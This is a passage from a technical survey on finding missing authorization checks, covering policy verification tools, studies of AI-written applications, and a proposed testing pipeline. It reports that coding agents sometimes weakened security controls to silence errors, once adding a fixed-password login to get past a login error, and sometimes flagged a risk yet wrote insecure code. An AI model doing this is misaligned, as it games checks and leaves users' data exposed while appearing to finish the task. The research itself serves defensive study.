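| `principal in context.org` | *a* ∈ *M*(*u*) ∧ org(*i*) ∉ *M*(*u*) | A solution, such as *M*(Ben) = {40}, *a* = 40, org(7301) = 12 |

The solution in the second row is Ben's successful request from the first section. The solver can choose any memberships and any owners, so a result of "no solution" holds for every possible database state.

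The proof in the first row is nearly trivial because the question negates the rule's condition. The check becomes useful once the policy has dozens of rules. If somebody adds a rule for support staff, the team can ask the same question again, and the solver will return a counterexample in which a support agent from outside the organization can read an invoice. The team then has to decide whether it wants that exception.

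For many languages, a solver can run out of time or give up. Cutler and colleagues left general loops and some other features out of Cedar so that a solver can always answer these questions. On their example policies, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) reports a computer-checked proof that the translation is correct, so every violation the analysis reports is real and it misses none.

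In *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, Gheorghiu (2026) objects that such checks assume a finished policy and that a team has to repeat them whenever it extends the rules. Each check takes a fraction of a second, so repeating them is a small burden.

### Rules that interfere with each other

A solver can also compare two versions of a policy. In an example from AWS, a photo service lets users view their own photos and any public image file. A developer splits this rule into three: owners may view their photos, everyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The solver reports that the new version allows less than the old one, though the two look equivalent. The `forbid` rule overrides the owner's `permit`, so owners can no longer see their own private photos.

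Errors inside a rule can do the opposite and open access. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule that fails during evaluation. Ignoring a broken `permit` only refuses people who should get in. But suppose a `forbid` rule should block invoices under a legal hold, and its author types `resource.onHold` where the data has `on_hold`. The rule fails on every invoice, so Cedar skips it and members can read the held invoices. Cedar's documentation recommends validating policies against the schema, which would catch this misspelling before the policy goes live.

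### Does the policy match what people meant?

Somebody has to supply the requirement that the solver checks the policy against. Reading the finished policy doesn't reliably show whether it is right. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested how well people review changes to AWS cloud policies, which use a different language from Cedar. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time without help and 93% of the time when a program also gave them a readable description of the requests that the policy allows.

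Language models were no better at this kind of reading. In the same study, reasoning models correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a given request in 59.1% to 67.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits the review into small decisions made before the policy is written. For the billing service, the tool would start from two sentences: members may read their organization's invoices, and nobody else may read them.

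1. **Propose small pieces.** A model proposes the schema and writes one short Cedar condition for each requirement. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
2. **Compute the target.** A program combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling limits what it may allow.
3. **Write the policy.** A model writes the whole policy, and the solver compares it with every floor and ceiling.
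4. **Repair it.** If a check fails, the model receives the counterexample and the direction of the error. For `principal in context.org`, it would get a request like Ben's and an instruction to tighten the rule. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar by default returns no policy.

The schema needs particular care because every later check uses it. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants to share an album with her band. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of every band can download the album, and no later check can find this mistake.

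On 221 benchmark tasks that came with a schema and a target, AutoCedar always reached a policy that met the target, at an average cost of under five cents. This shows that models can satisfy a solver, but not that the target was right. Two other tests also covered the intent, with GPT-6-Luna writing the policies both inside AutoCedar and on its own:

| Test | AutoCedar | The model on its own |
|---|---|---|
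| 200 written requirements, each with a known correct policy | 178 policies equivalent to the correct one | 132 |
| 316 access requests based on three sets of real requirements | 268 decided correctly | 109 |

The second gap depends heavily on one set of requirements, for a medical records system, where the model on its own used very broad permissions. On the other two sets, AutoCedar still led 89 to 58, out of 108 requests. The first result would probably be lower on ordinary company documents, because a model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, which made them unusually explicit.

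In the first test, AutoCedar completed 197 policies, and the solver certified every one against its target. Nineteen were still wrong because their targets were wrong. In 17 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies, so the solver would have rejected the correct policy. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested whether human reviewers would catch such mistakes when they approve the pieces.

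### Taking the intent from the repository

AutoCedar needs a requirements document, which many teams don't have. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) infers the intended policy from source code, comments and documentation instead. A search program picks out passages that concern authorization, and a model turns them into a policy. If the policy language's validator finds errors, the model repairs them. A model from a different company then reads the same passages and writes test requests, each with an expected decision.

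Mostofa and colleagues had a model write access policies for 228 GitHub repositories that already used a policy language (Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego). They hid the developers' own policies from the model.

| Language | Repositories | Developers' policies that failed validation | Agreement between Reparo's policies and the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 53 | 55.7% | 82.0–86.5% |
| OpenFGA | 75 | 40.6% | 98.2–99.6% |
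| Rego | 100 | 52.7% | 76.3–80.2% |

At least 99% of Reparo's policies passed validation after repair, and processing one repository cost between $0.55 and $1.57. The developers' policies failed at high rates, but not always because their rules were faulty. In one large project, adding a missing configuration file was enough to make the policy valid.

On 12 of the Cedar repositories, combining all three sources raised agreement to 91.9%, from 63.8% with code alone and 57.9% with documentation alone. Two people also checked 390 of the tests by hand and found more than nine in ten correct.

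A policy that matches the tests may still not match the developers' intent, since both models read the same passages and can misread them in the same way. In one photo-sharing application, the developers had given a single named user access to an album. Reparo's policy gave access to every logged-in user, and it matched all the tests. The album's name contained "Public", so the developers probably did want every logged-in user to have access, but the same generalization would be a leak for an album of medical images.

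Reparo also has the model follow the code when the code and the documentation disagree. That is a poor choice for finding missing checks. If the documentation reserves invoices for members but the endpoint is `login_only`, the model could write a policy that permits every logged-in user, and the flaw would then count as correct behavior. A team looking for flaws would want to see the disagreement rather than have a model resolve it. The same problem can arise with static analyzers that infer a policy from existing checks.

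### Flaws in a design

The Cedar checks above examine one request at a time, but some flaws appear only after a sequence of events. For example, a user might create an access token, leave the organization, and find that the token still works. A model checker can find such cases by exploring the sequences of events that a formal description of the system allows.

LL-Verifier, which Fang, Liu and Xing (2026), in *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning*, built for smart-home devices, has language models write that description:

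1. A model sorts the text about a device's protocol into rules, possible events, the starting state, and the security goals with assumptions about the attacker. A person checks the result.
2. Other models translate each part into a formal language, and a program returns any grammar errors for repair.
3. An existing model checker, Maude, searches for a sequence of events that violates a security goal, such as an attacker taking control of a device from a distance.

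LL-Verifier found 35 logic flaws across 27 devices, 30 of them previously unknown. Fang and colleagues confirmed all 30 on real devices, and 14 manufacturers have acknowledged flaws.

One of the flaws comes from two access lists that can differ. The owner of an Aqara smart-home hub can invite a guest through Aqara's app, and Aqara's cloud service records the permission. The hub also supports Matter, an industry standard that keeps its own list of authorized users on the device. A guest could get onto the device's list and stay there after the owner removed them in the app. Fang and colleagues found this flaw by modelling both protocols together.

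As with AutoCedar, stating the goal was the weak point. On a benchmark of 29 protocols, the models captured 96.8% of the rules but only 64.3% of the security properties. LL-Verifier also examines only designs, so it will not detect a check that a programmer leaves out when implementing a sound design.

### An endpoint that never calls the policy engine

The same gap exists in the billing service, even with a perfect Cedar policy. Cedar's documentation tells developers to call its engine before each operation, and the application then has to act on the answer. Here is one endpoint that does and one that doesn't:

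```python
def show_invoice(request, org_id, invoice_id):
    caller = require_login(request)
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    if not policy.is_authorized(caller, "ReadInvoice", invoice, org_id):
        raise Forbidden()
    return invoice.as_json()

def export_invoice(request, org_id, invoice_id):
    caller = require_login(request)
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    return invoice.as_pdf()
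```

The solver has proved that the policy never allows an outsider to read an invoice. The proof is correct, but it covers only the policy, not the code. Ben can still download invoice 7301 through `export_invoice` because that function never evaluates the policy.

In Lambers and colleagues' notation, the solver can prove statements about *P* (what the policy allows) but not about *I* (what the running service allows). The invoices are safe only if *I*(*c*) also implies *P*(*c*) for every call *c* that reads one, which depends on the application's code.

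Calling the engine isn't enough either, because its decision depends on the facts the application supplies. Suppose `show_invoice` gave Cedar the organization number from the address instead of the invoice's stored one. Cedar would apply the correct rule to a false record and allow Ben's request. The token-deletion flaw that Yang and colleagues found worked in a similar way. An endpoint that cancels invoices could also pass Cedar the wrong action, `ReadInvoice`, by mistake. Cedar's documentation leaves it to the application's developers to use policies correctly.

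Writing the policy down makes enforcement easier to check, because a simple static rule can list the endpoints that never call the policy engine. Checking that the call receives the right caller, operation and object takes more analysis, such as the origin tracing in FLINT.

### Rules inside the database

Another approach is to enforce the policy where the data is, so that a forgotten call does less harm. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, supports row-level security, in which the database applies a condition to each row that a query touches:

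```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY members_read ON invoices FOR SELECT
USING (org_id IN (
  SELECT m.org_id FROM memberships m
  WHERE m.user_id = current_setting('app.user_id')::int));
```

The application stores the caller's number in `app.user_id` before it runs a query. If Ben then calls `export_invoice`, the database returns no row for invoice 7301, although the endpoint contains no check. `login_only` becomes safe in the same way. But this protection can fail in several ways:

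- **The wrong database account.** By default, PostgreSQL doesn't apply these rules to the account that owns the table, and it never applies them to administrators. Applications often connect with the account that created their tables, so the rules may have no effect until the team forces them on the owner or switches accounts.
- **The wrong user.** Applications reuse database connections. If one request sets `app.user_id` for the whole connection and the next request fails to replace it, the second user sees the first user's invoices.
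- **A forgotten table.** The team must turn on the rules for each table. Protecting `invoices` does nothing for a direct query on `invoice_lines`.
- **Copies elsewhere.** Stored PDF files, caches and search indexes are outside the database's control.
- **Operations that look alike.** Correcting an address and cancelling an invoice are both updates to a row, so a rule about who may update invoices can't by itself reserve cancelling for accountants.

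### Frameworks that refuse by default

Some web frameworks can refuse every request to an endpoint unless a developer has declared who may use it. A new endpoint with no declaration, such as an administrator's page that somebody forgot to protect, then fails in its first test instead of working for everybody.

The protection covers only what the declaration specifies. Many teams make "any logged-in user" the default, and all four versions of the invoice endpoint meet that condition. Checks on individual objects are harder to automate because the framework must identify which object the endpoint will use. Django REST Framework, for example, runs its object checks when an endpoint loads the object through the framework's own method. If the endpoint queries the database directly, the checks don't run unless the developer calls them.

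Pundit, an authorization library for Ruby, can raise an error if an endpoint finishes without making an authorization call. This finds forgotten calls during testing, but the error comes after the endpoint's code has run, so a deletion may already have happened. A developer can also silence the error by marking the endpoint as exempt.

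## How often does AI-generated code omit authorization, and who reads it?

Row-level rules and frameworks that deny access by default protect an application only if its builder sets them up. Lovable, a service that builds web applications from written requests, produced sites whose databases had insufficient row-level rules. According to a 2025 vulnerability record, attackers could read users' data on these sites without logging in. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites this case and measures how common security flaws are in vibe-coded applications, which people build almost entirely by prompting.

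### Two hundred live applications

The researchers searched GitHub for traces that Lovable and Claude Code leave in a project. They kept applications in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of the 9,041 applications that qualified, 984 were web applications with a working public site. The researchers audited a random 200 of these in four steps:

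1. Two coding agents reviewed every application, each with two different sets of security instructions. They produced 11,150 reports.
2. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates.
3. Another agent traced how an attacker could reach each flaw and tried to build a harmless test request for the live site. This left 1,287.
4. Two researchers independently examined the code and the site. They kept the 1,186 flaws that both of them judged exploitable.

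At least one flaw turned up in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91.0%. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical in severity. The three largest categories were:

| Kind of flaw | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% |

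The share of applications with a missing authorization check is probably below 64%, because OWASP's broken access control category also covers other weaknesses. The audit seems fairly complete. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the reports and found nothing the audit had missed.

The study has no matching sample of applications written by people. OWASP reports broken access control in fewer than 4% of applications, but Deng and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because OWASP used different applications and methods. Yang and colleagues, however, used FLINT to find previously unknown authorization flaws in most of the popular open-source applications they examined, including Grafana, which people began writing long before coding agents existed. Those applications are probably much larger than the study's, so this result doesn't show that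 people do worse. But given this result, the 64% alone can't show that AI omits more checks than people do.

### How the flaws got in

Two of the researchers also read the code, comments and commit history behind each flaw to work out how it arose. They found eight failure modes:

| Failure mode | What happened | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rule | The code broke a rule that the request didn't mention, such as checking permissions on the server | 658 |
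| Demo-oriented design | The agent chose a shortcut that suits a demonstration, such as placeholder authorization | 174 |
| Incomplete change | A new protection didn't reach older code, or new code went around an existing protection | 110 |
| Side effect of a fix | The agent weakened a security control to make an error go away | 100 |
| Reliance on the user | The agent left a step to the user, who didn't take it | 72 |
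| Forgotten obligation | A gap that the code marked as temporary was still there at release | 50 |
| Hallucination | The code relied on something that doesn't exist, such as an invented encryption function | 13 |
| Insecure instruction | The project's written instructions asked for something unsafe | 9 |

Broken access control was prominent in five of the eight: hidden rules, demo shortcuts, incomplete changes, fixes and forgotten obligations. In one incomplete change, an agent wrote a check for access keys and applied it to a new group of endpoints but left 11 older ones open. A tool that compares endpoints, like RoleCast, is more likely to find such a flaw than a flaw caused by a hidden rule that the agent never applied anywhere.

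The counts are uncertain because the researchers rarely had the original prompts. They could identify an insecure instruction only if someone had saved it in the project or mentioned it in a comment. The user may therefore have asked for the unsafe behavior in some of the 658 cases counted as hidden rules.

### Which prompts and settings reduced the flaws

Deng and colleagues then took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They tried eight setups, three times per flaw, and checked whether the flaw came back. Each of the other seven setups differed from the first in one respect.

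| Setup | Runs that repeated the flaw |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, non-expert prompt | 25.7% |
| The prompt adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| The agent also has a set of security-hardening instructions | 11.9% |
| The prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
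| A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| The prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The two best setups cut the rate by more than half, though neither prompt revealed the flaw. The model could evidently already apply many of the rules, and it did so more often when the prompt emphasized security. In 90 of the 434 runs that repeated a flaw, the agent mentioned the risk but still wrote the insecure code, often adding a warning or comment instead of fixing it.

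The most detailed prompt produced the worst result. The researchers concluded from the agents' logs that technical detail led agents to follow the request more literally and rely less on their own judgment about security, and even a long description of a feature can omit who may use it.

The 70 flaws were of many kinds, and the study does not report results for authorization separately. The researchers also checked only for the original flaw, so they would have missed any new flaw that a run introduced while avoiding the original.

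### Applications built to order

*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports a controlled test of Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4). Each agent built the same small application for managing jobs three times in each of two web frameworks, FastAPI and Next.js, which gave 12 applications. The researchers used six prompts in sequence to request logins, file uploads, search, administrator functions, signed messages from another service, and settings for public release. They then attacked each application with 33 fixed tests, of which 25 covered requirements in the prompts and eight covered protections that nobody had requested.

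The prompts specified that users should see only their own jobs, that only a job's owner could share it, and that regular users should get an error from every administrator endpoint. Codex passed all the administrator tests and Claude Code passed 94.4%, with its failures in Next.js. Ong and Vikati don't report the IDOR test separately, but include it in a broader group of tests about logins, of which Claude Code passed 94.4% and Codex 80.6%. Neither agent did much beyond the request. For example, none of the 12 applications limited repeated login attempts.

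These results show how well agents carry out a stated policy. In *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog, three models each built a document portal twice, once directly and once after proposing a plan. The prompt mentioned logins, uploads, search, comments and several user roles, but it didn't include a policy on who may read which document.

A model that reviewed the code reported an IDOR in each of the six applications. Several applications checked ownership before deleting something but not before showing or downloading a document. One agent planned a separate step to harden its application's security, but that application had the same gap.

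Whether these are flaws depends on the missing policy. The owner of a portal where users search for documents and comment on them may well want everybody to read everything, in which case both the open reading and the checks on deletion would be correct. Datadog treats the open reading as critical, which is right for private files but not for a shared library. The safest conclusion is that all six agents picked the more open policy without being asked to pick one.

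Stating the policy in the prompt may not be enough when the rules are complicated. A talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) described a test by the security company Tenzai in which five coding agents each built three applications. The researchers confirmed every flaw by hand. The agents handled basic authorization reasonably well but struggled with more complex rules, even though the prompts gave clear and detailed guidance. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, improper authorization in APIs was among the most common flaws.

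Application size may also matter. *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports a scan by Theori, another security company. The scan covered 27 small applications that AI had built and one large application that AI had restructured to improve its security. Authorization flaws made up 11% of the findings in the small applications (22 of 196) and 28% in the large one (66 of 238). The small applications usually stopped one user from editing another's post. Theori explains that in a large application, a user who manages one message board may also be able to edit another. Role gates have the same weakness. But one large application can't establish a trend, and some of its flaws may come from the older code that the AI reworked.

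### Do agents avoid injection better than missing checks?

They do in small applications. The table classes cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser, as injection.

| Applications | Injection | Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Ong and Vikati: 12 small ones | No injection attack succeeded | Agents passed 94.4% and 100% of administrator tests |
| Tenzai: 15 | No exploitable database injection or cross-site scripting | Among the most common flaws |
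| Theori: 27 small ones | 3 findings | 22 findings |
| Theori: 1 large one | 41 findings | 66 findings |
| Deng and colleagues: 200 live ones | 199 flaws, in 54.0% of applications | 339 flaws in broken access control, in 64.0% of applications |

This is probably because an agent can prevent injection in any application by using a common database library in the normal way, but no library includes the application's rules for which users may read an invoice.

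The last two rows show that injection is not a solved problem. More than half of the live applications had an injection flaw, and Theori's large application had many. The live applications may have been written by older or weaker models, or developed for longer, with more chances for error, but the studies don't show which.

None of these tests had people build the same applications, so they can compare agents and kinds of flaw, but not AI with human developers. Theori says it has no human baseline.

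### Why a missing check survives development

A request such as "let members open an invoice" describes something that should work. An agent usually checks its code by running it, and a typical test logs in as somebody who is allowed to do the task:

```python
def test_open_invoice(client):
    client.login("ana")    # a member of organization 12
    reply = client.get("/orgs/12/invoices/7301")
    assert reply.status_code == 200
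```

All four versions of the invoice endpoint pass this test, because Ana is allowed to read the invoice. Exposing all three flawed versions takes two more tests, one for each address Ben tried. Whoever writes those tests has to know the policy. If the agent writes them, it may build the same wrong assumption into the code and the tests.

A check that is too strict is much easier to notice than one that is too loose, because it gives Ana an error that she or the agent will try to fix. The quickest fix is sometimes to remove the check. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 flaws to fixes of this kind, including a login endpoint with a fixed password that an agent had added to get around a login error. Repeated testing and repair therefore removes checks that are too strict but not those that are too loose.

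*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026) illustrates that code can work without enforcing authorization correctly. Three models each wrote the server side of five applications. DeepSeek V3.2's code built successfully most often but was also the most vulnerable, and its flaws included broken object level authorization (BOLA). Static analysis reported mainly configuration problems, and Khan found the serious flaws by attacking the applications by hand.

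It is harder to say how many omissions come from an unstated policy. Agents mostly enforced the rules that Ong and Vikati stated, and Datadog's agents left read access open when given no rule, but the applications and models differed. None of these studies tested this directly by giving one agent the same application with and without the policy.

### How much of the code do people read?

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ranks coding agents by what a person still has to approve. A person using the simplest tools accepts each suggested line, while a person using an autonomous agent sees only the finished result, which may be a pull request (a proposed code change) or an application that is already running.

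The best evidence from inside a company is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technical director asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the developers had roughly reached that target, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

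| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If that rise happened over the same period, the number of such pull requests grew about ninefold.

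When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew slightly more comments. All code got less review as the volume grew. The company they studied was unusual in putting no limit on spending for AI tools, so other companies may have changed less.

Open-source projects show a smaller difference on average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. A few very active contributors probably cause most of it.

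The review rate fell below 30% for one group, which the paper calls "fleet operators". It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI can explain only part of the low figure. The comparison also doesn't account for AI-written code with no visible trace.

A formal review may consist only of clicking "approve". None of these studies measured whether reviewers notice a missing authorization check, but there are reasons to expect them to miss many. A missing check doesn't appear in the changed lines that reviewers normally see, and the check could be in a file that the change doesn't touch.

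### Why the number of reversals says little

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise at the company. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that reversals miss many defects. Reversals are an especially weak measure of missing authorization.

Suppose an agent adds `export_invoice`, the endpoint that returns an invoice as a PDF without checking the caller. Members download their invoices without problems, so the team has no reason to reverse the change until somebody discovers that Ben can download those invoices too, which could take months. By then customers would rely on the export, so the team would probably keep it and add the missing check in a new pull request, and the flaw would not be counted among the reversals.

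Less reading can also lower the number of reversals, because people reverse only the mistakes they notice. The researchers also looked for later repairs and found that in the 14 days after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Two weeks is long enough for someone to notice a broken button, but a missing authorization check can go unnoticed until an outsider tries another customer's invoice number.

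## How should a pipeline be built when few people read the code?

By April 2026, about a third of the code changes at the company that He and colleagues followed had no review by a second person. A team like this can't count on a colleague to notice that an endpoint returns too much data. It needs tools to read most of the code and people to decide who should be allowed to do what.

The table shows one way to divide the work. The pipeline as a whole is a proposal, because different groups tested its parts separately and on different applications.

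| Stage | Evidence | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every endpoint | Reading endpoints one at a time raised detection from 3 to 18 of 30 flaws | Combining the framework's list with a model's |
| 2. Block a merge if a new endpoint declares no guard | Some frameworks already refuse undeclared endpoints | Using the block to reduce flaws in AI-written code |
| 3. Have a model state who may access what | Models drafted policies that mostly agreed with known requirements | Searching for missing checks with the draft |
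| 4. Have a person approve the statement | People judged policy changes much better with a readable description | Relying on them to catch a wrong rule in a model's draft |
| 5. Verify the guards | Verification raised FLINT's share of separated pairs from 38.8% to 62.8% | Pairing the verifier with an agent that reads the whole repository |
| 6. Confirm suspected flaws by running the application | Two-account tests confirmed 112 new flaws in open-source software | Automating the test for every endpoint |
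| 7. Repeat after each change | ABSENTIA reused a median of 37% of its verdicts with no visible loss of recall | Doing this for everyday changes |

### Listing endpoints and blocking undeclared ones

If the web framework can print its registered endpoints, a team should start from that list and add any others that a model finds in the code. Later stages cannot recover an endpoint that is missing from both the framework's list and the model's findings.

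Each endpoint then declares which access rule applies to it:

```python
@endpoint("GET", "/orgs/<org_id>/invoices/<invoice_id>", access="invoice.read")
def show_invoice(request, org_id, invoice_id):
    ...
```

A short program can check the declarations before every merge:

```python
approved = load_access_statement()
for e in app.endpoints():
    if e.access not in approved:
        fail(f"{e.path} declares no approved access rule")
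```

This check catches an administrator's page that somebody forgot to protect, and it gives the same answer every time. It doesn't test whether the code enforces the rule, so `login_only` would pass with the declaration above. But the declaration gives the later stages the rule to test.

Agents sometimes weaken a security control to get rid of an error, so an agent whose merge fails may pick the loosest rule that lets the merge through, such as one that allows any logged-in user. A person should confirm every new endpoint that uses a rule this open.

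### A statement that a person can approve

The rules can fit in a short table. For the billing service it might begin like this:

| Object | Who may read it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Members of its organization | Accountants of its organization |
| Membership | Members of the same organization | Administrators of that organization |
| Price list | Everyone, without a login | The service's own staff |

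A model can draft this table from the documentation, the database and the code. If it relies on the code alone, it may turn the flaw in `login_only` into a rule. That mistake is much easier to notice in the table than in the code, where a reviewer would have to spot a missing line. Anyone in the accounts department can reject the sentence "any logged-in user may read any invoice" without knowing Python.

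The evidence that people approve such statements reliably is indirect. In the test by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, reviewers of policy changes were right 39% of the time without help and 93% with a readable description of what the policy allowed. In the later AutoCedar tests, most of the wrong targets required the policy to allow something it should have denied. A draft should therefore show who gains access under each rule, with a few named cases such as "Ben, of organization 40, can't read invoice 7301". Named cases are probably easier to judge than general rules, but that is a guess.

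### Checking the code against the statement

In the next stage, a separate agent reviews each endpoint. It receives the approved rule and must cite the lines that enforce it. A verifier like FLINT's then tests the cited lines. Having the rule should help the agent a great deal, since the models' most common problem in the AnonVul experiment was failing to work out the rule.

The statement can also remove false alarms about public data. One application with many public endpoints accounted for 111 of FLINT's reports. If a person had approved a rule that everyone may read that application's public objects, a program could have dropped most of those reports.

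The program should drop a report because it matches an approved rule, not because a model labels the guard unnecessary. FLINT's model dismissed the flaw that let staff take over administrators' accounts on a commerce platform. An approved rule that customer managers may edit only customers' accounts would have kept that report open.

### The two-account test

Reading code produces a suspicion, and running the application can confirm it. Yang and colleagues confirmed FLINT's new flaws this way, with two accounts on local copies. The largest test of this kind on live websites comes from El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock, in *403 Forbidden?* They registered two accounts on each site and used only those, so that no stranger's data was at risk. On the billing service, their method would work like this:

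1. **Record pairs of requests.** A person uses the service as Ana, a member of organization 12. A second browser, logged in as Ben, copies each click and form entry. Ana opens invoice 7301, and Ben opens invoice 8810, which belongs to organization 40.
2. **Find the identifiers.** A program compares the two requests and picks out the values that differ and look like object identifiers, here the organization and invoice numbers.
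3. **Swap them.** The program keeps Ben's login and inserts Ana's identifiers. If a request has several identifiers, it tries every combination, up to 16 requests per endpoint.
4. **Compare the responses.** If Ben's new response resembles Ana's original one more than his own, he has probably received her data.
5. **Judge the result.** A person decides whether the object was private and whether an attacker could do harm with it.

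Trying every combination matters, because no single request exposes all three flawed versions of the invoice endpoint:

| Request with Ben's login | `login_only` | `link_only` | `member_only` | `both_checks` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/orgs/40/invoices/7301` | Ana's invoice | Error | Ana's invoice | Error |
| `/orgs/12/invoices/8810` | Ben's own invoice | Error | Error | Error |
| `/orgs/12/invoices/7301` | Ana's invoice | Ana's invoice | Error | Error |

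The program has to compare responses because, in the second row, `login_only` returns a success code even though Ben gets only his own invoice.

### What the test found on 100 live sites

The researchers completed the test on 100 popular sites, which produced 584 distinct endpoints to probe. Thirty of these endpoints, on 15 sites, responded improperly, and 19 of the 30, on seven sites, were exploitable. On one news site, the donation page accepted any user's email address and returned a token that gave access to that person's payment information and purchase history.

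Seven sites in 100 is a minimum, because the method could miss flaws in several ways:

- **Unvisited functions.** A visit took less than eight minutes on average, and the researchers made no payments and avoided functions that need an elaborate account history.
- **One role.** Both accounts had the same role, so the test couldn't show whether a customer could reach an administrator's functions.
- **Filtering.** On a sample of 3,000 request pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the program that picks requests to probe kept only 71% of the relevant ones.

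False alarms were common too. Public resources accounted for 43% of the 584 endpoints. Most were static files such as images, but some were functions such as bookmarking an article, which involves a user, an identifier and an action, just as a private operation does. A few sites returned error messages with a success status code, so a program that checks only the status code can treat a failed request as successful.

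A team that tests its own software can avoid many of these limits. It can run a private copy with invented data, create accounts for every role, use test payments and work from its own list of endpoints. For the billing service, six callers would cover many cases: a member and an accountant in each of two organizations, someone who has left an organization, and a visitor without a login. Sending one request per caller to each of 220 endpoints takes only 1,320 requests, though endpoints with several identifiers need more.

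Whether open access is a flaw still depends on the site's policy. A document-signing site in the study protected each signing request with a token of 70 random characters, but anyone who had the token could open the files. The researchers counted this as a flaw because the site tied each request to particular signers by email address. Another service might deliberately let anyone with the link see the document, and its access statement should record that.

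### Changes, and attacks that a program can judge

Comparing responses works for testing operations that read data, but less well for those that change it. An endpoint that cancels an invoice may return the same short confirmation whether or not the cancellation happened. *BACScan* (2025) therefore identifies which other pages depend on an operation and checks them for its effect. After Ben tries to cancel Ana's invoice, for example, it could check the page where Ana sees the invoice's status. The tool found 89 flaws in 20 applications, 54 of them previously unreported. Like any tool that tests from outside, it can find flaws only in functions it reaches, and this count doesn't show how many it missed.

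*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the judgment. The system generates static detectors from known vulnerabilities and runs them on a project. A model then attacks a working copy of the software, and a small trusted program decides whether the attack succeeded, without relying on the model's explanation. To test for unauthorized file reading, the program hides a random secret in a file and accepts the attack only if it returns the secret.

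The system detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities. In a scan of 50 widely used projects, it reduced 17,574 candidates to 510 accepted attacks for $2,828, or about $5.50 per accepted attack. The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and 12 have received public vulnerability numbers so far.

These results provide little evidence about missing authorization. Antiproof's closest check, for authentication bypass, accepts an attack only if a request reaches a protected endpoint without a login. Ben has a login, so his attack on invoice 7301 would not count. Shakevsky and colleagues describe no check for whether one user can reach another's data, and they acknowledge that experts may have to write new checks for other kinds of harm.

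Such a check would be simple to write for the billing service. The team could hide a secret in the memo of Ana's invoice, give the attacking model only Ben's account, and accept the attack if the secret appears in a response. To detect changes, the check could compare Ana's invoice before and after the attack. AnonVul's hidden detectors worked similarly.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The request may have failed because of an expired session or a missing form field, and another request might work. Each forbidden request should have a matching request that succeeds for a permitted user in the same situation. Even then, the team should use the results to decide which reports to read first, not to delete unconfirmed ones. Suppose the endpoint list covers 95% of the flaws, the code review flags 85% of those, and the attack reproduces 80% of what the review flags. A team that reads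 only confirmed reports would find about 65% of the flaws (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80), compared with about 81% if it read every report.

### Can the model also repair what it finds?

*Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) tested this on a course management web application that a model had written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. Of the 23 flaws in the complete applications, 16 were in OWASP's broken access control category. ChatGPT-5 looked for flaws and wrote a repair, which then had to pass two sets of tests. The exploit tests tried the known attacks, and the functional tests checked that permitted users could still do their work. If either set failed, the model could try again, for up to four rounds in all.

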